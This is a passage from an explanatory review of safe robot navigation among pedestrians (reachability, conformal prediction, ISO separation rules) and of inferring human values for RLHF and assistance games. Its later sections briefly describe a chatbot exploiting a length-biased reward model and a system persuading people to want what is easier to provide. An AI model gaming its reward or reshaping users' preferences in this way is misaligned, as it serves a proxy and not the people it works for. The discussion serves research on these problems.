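A robot can also plan without guessing anyone's goal. Reachability analysis calculates the area a person could reach within a given time, and the robot stays out of it. If someone can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, they could be anywhere within 2 m after one second and 4 m after two. From the middle of a 3 m wide corridor, this area reaches both walls in 0.75 s. A robot that needs to plan further ahead than that will freeze, even if the person is standing still.

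*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* describes a compromise for self-driving cars. A neural network forecasts how another driver will steer and accelerate, and the method divides the variance of that forecast by a confidence value of at most 1. If confidence falls to 0.25, the variance becomes four times as large and the range of likely actions twice as wide. The method then finds every position the driver could reach with actions in that range. This calculation is slow, so a second network learns the results in advance for different confidence levels.

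In a simulated junction, an oncoming driver made a U-turn that the original forecast had not allowed for. A car that tracked its confidence detected the danger two seconds earlier than one that did not, and it stopped in time. The other car crashed. However, tracking confidence protects only against actions inside the chosen range, and widening that range brings back the problem of the blocked corridor.

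### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from a predictor's past errors. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, explain the basic method:

1. Measure how far each of n past forecasts was from the person's actual position.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, α, and take error number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

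With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error, say 0.8 m. If the next walk comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being no more than 0.8 m. This holds for any predictor, because a poor one gets a wider margin.

But the 95% is an average over everyone. If 4% of the people in a station use wheelchairs, the forecasts could fail for every one of them and still meet the target.

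The guarantee also weakens when the robot needs several forecasts to be right at once. Huang and colleagues set α = 0.05 for each of five forecast steps, which guarantees only a 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% chance that one person stays within the margin at all five. For ten people, the same calculation gives 1 − 10 × 5 × 0.05 = −1.5, which is below zero, so there is no guarantee. A 95% guarantee for all ten would need α = 0.001 and at least 999 past errors to calculate the margin.

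Industrial certification is far stricter, commonly requiring fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for robots that work beside people. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to forecast where the parts of a worker's body would be. The predicted regions had less than a seventh of the volume of worst-case regions that allowed for movement at 2 m/s in any direction, which would make them about half as wide if the shapes were the same.

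Thumm and colleagues calculated a dangerous failure rate of at most 0.95 per million hours, just inside the limit. They assumed that a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If someone were always there and the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be about 25 per million hours. Their system also checks for unfamiliar poses, because the guarantee may not hold for a person who moves unlike anyone in the calibration data. When it detects an unfamiliar pose, it continues from an earlier forecast, which reduced interruptions by 24% in their trials.

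### When the margin changes how people walk

Conformal prediction requires new walks to come from the same distribution as old ones, but a robot's own behaviour can change how people walk. Suppose a robot passes people at a distance and finds that 95% of its prediction errors are below 0.4 m. It adopts 0.4 m as its margin and starts passing closer. People now swerve, and that figure rises to 0.7 m. The robot widens its margin to match, but then people walk straighter again and the errors shrink, so the new margin is too wide.

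Huang and colleagues' remedy is to simulate people reacting to the robot's current plan, calculate a new margin from the simulated errors, then plan again. In tests with ten simulated people, forecast errors stayed within this margin 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a margin calculated in advance without a robot present. Both exceeded the 75% target. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs with the recalculated margin and 99% with the one calculated in advance, so keeping more errors within the margin did not make the robot more successful.

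The theoretical guarantee applies only if the repeated planning settles on a stable answer. Huang and colleagues also used ORCA both to simulate reactions and to control the people in the tests, so the robot planned with an accurate model of the people it encountered, but real people may react quite differently.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how fast the margin can change. The method starts with a very wide margin and measures the errors. Before reducing the margin, it adds an allowance for how much the change could alter people's movements.

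They tested this on a simulated quadcopter flying among five others. It began with a margin of 8 m, and the measured error was about 1.31 m. They assumed that each metre of change in the margin would shift the others' paths by at most 0.6 m. The smallest safe new margin is then 3.82 m, because

1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) ≈ 3.82

After a few more rounds the margin was close to 1 m. It did settle in this test, but the proof that it will settle applies only when the value that was 0.6 here is below a third.

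In another simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a passing car, but the predictor assumed the pedestrian would ignore it. The target was for 90% of walks to stay within a margin around the predicted path. A margin calculated once, without interaction, was about 0.54 m, and almost no walks stayed within it. The gradual method met the target and settled at about 0.78 m. A walk outside the margin is not necessarily a collision. Here, the forecast was wrong partly because the pedestrian was getting out of the car's way.

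The method needs a known limit on how strongly people respond to the robot, and there may not be a useful one. If a car slows slightly, for example, someone waiting at the kerb may decide to cross and end up several metres from where they would have been. The method also needs a starting margin that is already safe. In the pedestrian simulation, it used 1,000 runs for each update, and a delivery robot rarely repeats the same encounter that many times.

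A robot can instead adjust its margin continuously, widening it after large errors and narrowing it when forecasts are accurate. This usually guarantees a failure rate only over the long run. A robot could meet a 5% target with no failures on quiet mornings and many at rush hour. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes such long-run averages from guarantees that hold after each change in the robot's behaviour.

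Adaptive margins can also grow until they block every path. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that treated the margins as hard limits in a simulated stream of eight oncoming people. It reached its goal in none of ten runs and took 102 s on average. The paper's own planner treats the margin as a penalty when it looks for a path, then checks whether the path respects the full margin. If not, it tries holding still, slowing or turning while braking. If none of those passes the check, it brakes and records that it had no certified option. This planner reached the goal in nine of ten runs and took 39 s on average.

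Recording the moments when the robot has no certified option matters because the guarantee doesn't cover them. If the target failure rate is 5% and the robot has no certified option 20% of the time, it could be too close to people up to about 25% of the time. Times when the sensors miss someone add to that figure.

### Keeping away from unpredictable people

A robot can also learn to keep farther away from people whose movements are hard to predict. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024) modified the reinforcement-learning planner SARL to do this. The planner was trained among simulated people who mixed ordinary ORCA movement with a gradually increasing amount of random movement. A separate network estimated how erratic each person was, from 0 for ordinary walking to 1 for completely random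 movement. The robot lost reward if it came within 0.2 m of a predictable person, or within 0.7 m of someone who scored 0.5.

They then added these changes one at a time and tested each version in 100 simulated scenes, with up to 20 people who followed three models of walking.

| Version | Total collisions | Scenes with a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 153 | 26% | 74% |
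| Trained among erratic people | 39 | 13% | 85% |
| Also estimates how erratic each person is | 84 | 20% | 75% |
| Also keeps further from erratic people | 28 | 11% | 87% |

The full method had 82% fewer collisions than the original, but training the robot among erratic people was enough to achieve most of that reduction. Estimating who was erratic made the robot perform worse unless it was also given a reason to keep away from them. The robot spent less time in people's personal space with the full method than with the new training alone, 10.8% compared with 13.5%.

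Keeping further from everyone was not a good substitute, because in a separate test, policies trained with a larger fixed distance often ran out of time before reaching the goal.

Pohland and colleagues also put the policy on a small robot with one camera. It stayed further away from people who stood still or stopped suddenly than the original SARL did. Both behaviours were unfamiliar because the simulated people in training never stopped moving. So "unpredictable" means different from the training data, and someone waiting for a bus could be labelled unpredictable. The robot processed images too slowly for the researchers to test more erratic movement, such as zigzagging.

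Keeping extra distance is also of little use in a narrow corridor, where a robot has no room to do so. Pohland and colleagues suggest that the robot could change its speed instead.

### Rules that infer no intention

Industrial robots often follow a rule called speed and separation monitoring, which is based only on distance and speed. In the version described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows down steadily once a person crosses an outer boundary and stops if they cross an inner one, whatever their reason for being there.

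The rule comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2025 standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2, puts the distance formula in a mandatory annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms:

S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

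- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop.
- S_s is the distance it travels while braking.
- C allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensors detect them.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a related standard, ISO 13855, sets the speed of a walking person at 1.6 m/s. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.5 s. In that time, the person covers 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m, while the robot covers 0.1 m before braking and 0.25 m during braking. The required distance between them is therefore about 1.3 m, before allowances for reach and measurement error.

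That is hard to maintain in a crowd. At one person per square metre, about five people would be within 1.3 m of the robot. Slowing down helps a lot because a slower robot also stops sooner. The table assumes the same reaction time and braking strength throughout and ignores the robot's size.

| Robot's speed | Required distance before allowances | People within it at 1 per square metre |
|---|---|---|
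| 1 m/s | 1.31 m | 5.4 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.67 m | 1.4 |
| 0.33 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.7 |

The robot in the Michigan hallway moved at 0.33 m/s. At that speed it could pass one person and obey the rule if the allowances were small, but it would still have to stop often in a crowd of this density.

The rule contains a model of a person, although it infers no intention. According to *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the usual version limits the robot's speed as though the person will keep approaching at a constant speed. If the person moves faster than that, the margin is too small. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.8 m in the 0.6 s that the robot in the example needs to stop, so the robot would need a margin of 2.15 m instead of 1.31 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes only 0.8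 m/s, because its workspace is small.

The formula also needs a reliable stopping time, which a humanoid may not have, because how quickly it can stop depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest stopping time measured and does not present the resulting distance as certified.

These standards don't apply to most robots in public places. ISO (2025) limits ISO 10218-2 to industrial robot applications and cells. The companion standard for the robots themselves, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes mobile platforms and service robots that the public can use. A pavement robot could still use the formula to choose its speed, but it would not have a factory's fences, trained staff or control over who comes near. Even in a factory, the rule slows production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation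 for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that a stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added 11% to production time, compared with running without safety stops.

### The cost of caution and the cost of error

Any limit on acceptable risk implies a judgement about how bad a collision is compared with a delay. Suppose a robot can avoid a possible collision by waiting 2 s. If it goes ahead whenever the risk is below 1%, it treats a collision as no worse than 2 / 0.01 = 200 s of waiting, which is far too low a value for an injury. A robot that keeps replanning will avoid many of the possible collisions it initially predicts, so the real trade-off is less severe, but someone still has to choose the limit. Fisac and colleagues leave that choice to the system's designers or operators.

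In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in simulated crowds of 20 people. They trained a cautious policy among people who ignored the robot and a cooperative policy among people who made room for it. Their own method estimates who nearby is reacting to the robot, giving more weight to people who are close and in front, and uses that estimate to set the robot's behaviour somewhere between cautious and cooperative. They ran each policy 1,250 times in each kind of crowd.

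| Policy | Collisions when nobody reacts | Collisions when half react | Travel time when half react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.8% | 1.4% | 16.6 s |
| Adapts to the people nearby | 4.5% | 3.9% | 13.7 s |
| Relies on cooperation | 40.5% | 17.6% | 11.4 s |

The cooperative policy reached its goal in 99.2% of runs when everyone made room, but in 59.5% when nobody did. The cautious policy did well in both crowds, but it travelled farther than the cooperative policy even when everyone made room, averaging 16.2 m compared with 10.7 m.

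In the mixed crowd, the adaptive policy saved 2.9 s per trip compared with the cautious one but collided in an extra 2.6% of trips. Over 100 trips, it would save about 290 s and cause 2.6 more collisions, which is slightly under two minutes saved per extra collision. The cooperative policy would save only about half a minute per extra collision. Adapting is therefore a much better tradeoff than assuming cooperation, but two minutes is still a small gain for each additional collision with a person.

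The simulation probably exaggerates how often the robot would hit people, because simulated people who ignored it would walk straight into it, while most real pedestrians avoid a robot they have seen. But the robot would also be worse at telling which real people were reacting to it. Its estimates were right 85% of the time in simulation. On the Bonn recordings of people near a moving robot, they scored 73% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. In the trials with a real robot, Santjoko and colleagues told it which people would react, so those trials did not test the estimates.

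Santjoko and colleagues also point out that a forecasting error is not always a sign of danger. A person who unexpectedly steps aside leaves the robot more space, but a method that widens its margin after every error may keep the robot from using it. A robot that tracks only its confidence in the model, and not the person's willingness to yield, will be too cautious around helpful people.

Delays and collisions also affect different people. When a delivery robot waits, its operator and a customer lose a few seconds, whereas a collision hurts a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. An operator that considers only its own losses will therefore make its robots less cautious than they should be. But caution can also harm bystanders, as when a robot stops on a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs.

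Slowing down avoids some of these problems because it takes up no extra floor space. Halving the speed from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s roughly halves the distance the robot needs under the ISO formula, and the robot would carry only a quarter of the kinetic energy into a collision. It also adds 10 s to a 10 m crossing and may cause a queue behind the robot.

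## What do these failures say about learning values from behaviour?

A robot can keep a safe distance from someone without knowing what they want, but a system meant to act on people's values has to estimate what people want or care about from their behaviour or choices. This is called value inference. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its standard form uses the same mathematics as the two-door example.

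### The same formula for doors and answers

If a person chooses between two options with rewards r₁ and r₂, the Boltzmann model gives the probability of the first as

P(1) = exp(β·r₁) / (exp(β·r₁) + exp(β·r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r₁ − r₂)))

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models human comparisons this way, as one case of a scheme that also covers demonstrations, rewards and punishments. With β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model suited to problems such as ranking sports teams. A team rated one point above its opponent should win 73% of their matches, and a team two points above should win 88%.

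Developers use the formula to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. In the usual method, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers take a trained language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

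*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that people usually compare a given pair of answers only once, whereas sports teams play many matches. The network therefore has to use people's choices between other, similar answers to estimate how strongly they prefer one answer in the pair.

### Strong wants or careful choices

Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. At least three explanations fit equally well:

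| β | Reward of tea minus reward of coffee | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | She much prefers tea but chooses carelessly |
| 10 | 0.2 | She slightly prefers tea and chooses carefully |
| −1 | −2 | She prefers coffee but tends to pick what she likes less |

Her choices depend only on the product of β and the reward difference, which is 2 in every row. They therefore can't rule out the last explanation, even though it sounds absurd.

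If β is positive and constant, a system serving only this woman doesn't need to know its exact value, because she should get tea whatever it is. The value matters when a system has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose her flatmate picks coffee 62% of the time, which gives a product of 0.5. If both have a β of 1, her preference is four times as strong as the flatmate's. But if the flatmate is distracted and has a β of 0.1, the flatmate's preference has a strength of 5, while hers is 2.

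If β changes from one comparison to the next, the inferred ranking can be wrong even for one person. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% of the time, and B over C 62% of the time. A wins both its comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry model scores A at about 0.27, B at 0.33 and C at 0, so it ranks B first. B's clear win over C raises its score, although people may just have paid more attention to that comparison. The paper also proves that if β can differ for every pair, any scores that put each pair in the right order can fit the choices perfectly.

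### Why simplicity may not settle it

Watching someone for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer then has to split this behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. For any reward at all, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour. Someone who walks to door A might, for example:

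- want to reach A and plan well
- want nothing and follow a fixed rule that leads there
- want to take each of those steps for its own sake
- want to avoid A and plan as badly as possible

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The programs for the fixed rule and the love of each step need little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce. The explanation that combines wanting to avoid A with planning badly adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so its program is barely longer.

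They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than saying that the person follows a fixed rule or loves each step they take, because it has to record which actions are mistakes. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A description of the behaviour has to include that effect, but calling it a bias requires a further judgement.

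This last argument is open to challenge. If people really do pursue goals imperfectly, a sensible explanation of their behaviour could be long and still be the shortest one that produces it. Similar reasoning would also seem to stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, because every observation also fits a theory in which the starting conditions already contain everything that happens and the laws do nothing.

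The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. Suppose it takes five more bits to write down than the sensible one, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. The reversed explanation is then 1/32 as probable as the sensible one, which is high for a mistake that would make a system work against everything a person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable decision. The system can't learn these by observing people, but people must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's motives.

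A robot mostly avoids the problem because it only needs to forecast where the walker will go, and all four explanations predict door A. A system trying to help would also need to know what the walker wants, so that it could hold the door open for someone who wanted to reach A and lock it for someone who wanted to avoid it. Few people would dispute that someone who walks to a door usually wants to go through it, but people disagree much more about which of someone's other choices are mistakes.

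### How much harm a wrong model of people does

In practice, engineers assume a planner, usually the Boltzmann model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that assumption inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate with unlimited data. A system that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any. A system that assumes the Boltzmann model still learns the best way to behave if people take the best action more often than any other, but it can correctly rank all ways of behaving only if it is wrong about nothing except the value of β.

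If β is the same in every situation, a wrong value does no harm there because the learned reward grows or shrinks to compensate. A robot that fixes the reward in advance can't make this adjustment, which is why β affected its beliefs so much in the two-door example.

None of these models tolerates a mistake about how much people discount later rewards or about what their actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) asks whether a small mistake of this kind causes only a small error in the inferred reward. It measures error from 0, when two rewards rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. It finds no guarantee that the error stays below 0.5, however small the mistake.

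This can happen when a large loss and a large gain nearly cancel. Suppose someone loses 100 points on leaving a room and gains 101 one step later. If a reward one step away counts for 99.5% of an immediate one, leaving is worth 0.995 × 101 − 100 ≈ 0.5 points. If it counts for 98%, leaving is worth about −1 point, so the person should stay.

Few people have wants like these, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance might remove the worst cases. In their 2022 paper, they note that discounting does not affect the best course of action if only a single step brings reward. Someone who just wants to get through a door is close to this case, so inferring a destination should be less fragile than inferring everything a person values.

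Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They did find a bad worst case, by constructing an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but is unusually likely to take the very actions in the data. The squared error in the inferred reward can then exceed half the largest possible value. But such a person is unlikely to exist, and under an extra condition they proved that

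expected reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

The reward error is the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. The model error is how far the predicted probabilities of people's actions are from the real ones, and c is a constant that depends on how choices respond to the reward. Halving the model error therefore halves the limit on the reward error. The condition is roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who prefers chocolate to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

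Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with 10 people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a network to imitate the players, then inferred the landing pad's position using models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation network. The closer the model was to human play, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

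That supports better models of people, but the only unknown was the position of a landing pad, which is more like a pedestrian's destination than a person's values. Skalse and Abate also object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because two tiny rewards can be very close in size but opposite in sign, and so lead to opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its condition doesn't hold could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

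The kind of mistake people make also matters. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did much more harm than the irrationality itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a small reward nearby and missed a larger one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude the two rewards were nearly equal. In other simulations of short-sighted people, estimating β instead of fixing it substantially improved inference from comparisons, but only over a limited range of short-sightedness (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022).

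A learner's preferences can also be hard to infer because people may learn to choose well without revealing how they would rank the options they avoid, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows.

### Training language models on biased choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what happens when people's choices are systematically wrong. They used questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, and paired each correct answer with a biased one. Their simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

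| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| On the choices, with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| On the choices, with a separate β for each | 67.6% |

With β fixed, the model learned the annotators' biases almost perfectly. In the more successful version, another language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the method lowered β for choices that seemed biased. Suppose β is 0.1 for each of three biased choices and 0.9 for one sound choice. If the reward model starts by scoring both answers equally, the biased choices push it one way with a combined strength of 0.3, and the sound choice pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.9.

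Fisac and colleagues' robot also lowers β when its model of a person seems unreliable, but it relies on how poorly the person's movements fit the model. Horter and colleagues instead rely on a judge's opinion of which choices are mistakes, so their method works only as well as the judge does. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

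The judge therefore supplies the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot provide. Relying on a judge is reasonable for a question about probability, which has a correct answer. It is much harder to justify when people disagree about what matters, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

Language models may also be wrong about how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions from models such as GPT-4o with a large set of human decisions and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. Those models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

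### What carries over from robots

Hong and colleagues present their work as a contribution to aligning AI with what people want, and give the example of a robot arm that infers the wrong goal because its operator finds the controls unfamiliar. Robots' failures among pedestrians are only an analogy for failures to infer values. The pedestrian studies didn't measure values, so they can suggest where value inference might fail but not how often it does.

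**Missing goals.** In the two-door example, when the person stepped straight back, the robot learned nothing about where they were going. A similar problem arises when people choose between two answers to train a reward model. Someone who thinks both answers are terrible may pick at random, and the model then learns that they are equally good. It can't learn from that choice that both are bad, because its prediction depends only on the difference between their scores.

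A reward model doesn't need a fixed list of goals, so it can represent far more possibilities than the robot that considers only two doors as destinations. But that robot soon gets evidence of its mistake, when the person stops at the drinks machine, while a chatbot may get none because its user may accept a poor answer without showing that they wanted something else.

A predictor trained mostly on people who walk may fail for wheelchair users, and a reward model trained on one group's choices may fail for another group. Adding recordings of wheelchair users can help the robot's predictor, because they show how wheelchair users move. But a more representative set of choices would not settle whose values a system should follow. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry score to these choices amounts to assuming that everyone prefers A by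 ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and sometimes chooses B by mistake. A chatbot trained to maximise that score would always give A, even to the people who prefer B. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

When people change in response to a system, the problem is worse for learning values than for predicting how they walk. Pedestrians change their paths when a robot approaches, but they usually still want to reach the same place, so engineers can use that destination to judge whether the robot helped or got in the way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. A system that measures success only by whether people get what they say they want can't distinguish helping them from persuading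 them to want something easier to provide.

Average displacement error was a poor guide to how comfortable people felt around a robot, and a reward model's accuracy can mislead in a similar way. If the longer answer is better in 80% of comparisons, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer is 80% accurate. But a chatbot trained to maximise that model's score will write answers that are far too long. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case in which a reward that looks predictive in training lowers the share of answers people find acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists knowing when such optimisation stays safe among the field's most important open problems.

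After 4.8 seconds, the robot can compare its forecast with where the person went, but no later observation reveals a person's true values in the same way. Researchers can ask people whether they are happy with a decision, but the answer is more behaviour to interpret. The tests described above had correct answers only because the researchers chose landing pads and questions about reasoning, so these tests can't show how well the same methods would recover values that nobody knows in advance.

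### Whether preferences are the right target

Better inference would not help if preferences were the wrong thing to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the view that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences, or many people's preferences added together, as fully as possible. It argues that preferences are not basic, because people form them from their reasons and values. It proposes that a system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate.

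Robots already follow some rules of this kind. A self-driving car has to stop for a school bus with flashing lights whatever the children intend, and a delivery robot should keep a kerb ramp clear without first estimating how much a wheelchair user wants to use it. These rules avoid some errors caused by misreading behaviour.

But somebody has to choose the rules, and they need to know what the people affected care about. Preferences are useful evidence of this, even if they aren't the final standard. The kerb ramp also shows how a rule can leave people out, since someone who never needs a ramp may not think to include one.

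### Keeping uncertainty and asking

A system can also represent uncertainty about what someone wants. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant try to maximise the same reward, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that reward is. It can learn by observing what the person does or by asking them.

Suppose an assistant gains 1 point for doing what a person wants, loses 1 for doing the opposite, and loses 0.1 for asking a question. If it is 70% sure what the person wants, it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average by acting at once, and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 by asking first. It should ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

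That works only if the assistant's confidence is justified. If it is 97% sure but right only 60% of the time, it will act without asking and average 0.2 points. Standard reward models make justified confidence harder to achieve because they give each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) points out.

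The goals the assistant considers also have to include the true one. If the assistant gives that goal a probability of zero, it will never infer it from behaviour, however long it watches. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but even a list that long can omit the true goal.

The assumption that people and robots share a reward fits pedestrians badly, since someone walking home has no stake in a robot's delivery. The organisers of *M.I.L.E*, a robotics workshop at IEEE RO-MAN in August 2026, also questioned the usual assumption that people and robots share a goal. The assumption fits an assistant working for one person better, and the assistant also has more time. A pavement robot may have four seconds before it meets a stranger, whereas a chatbot can usually wait for a reply and ask again if the answer is unclear.
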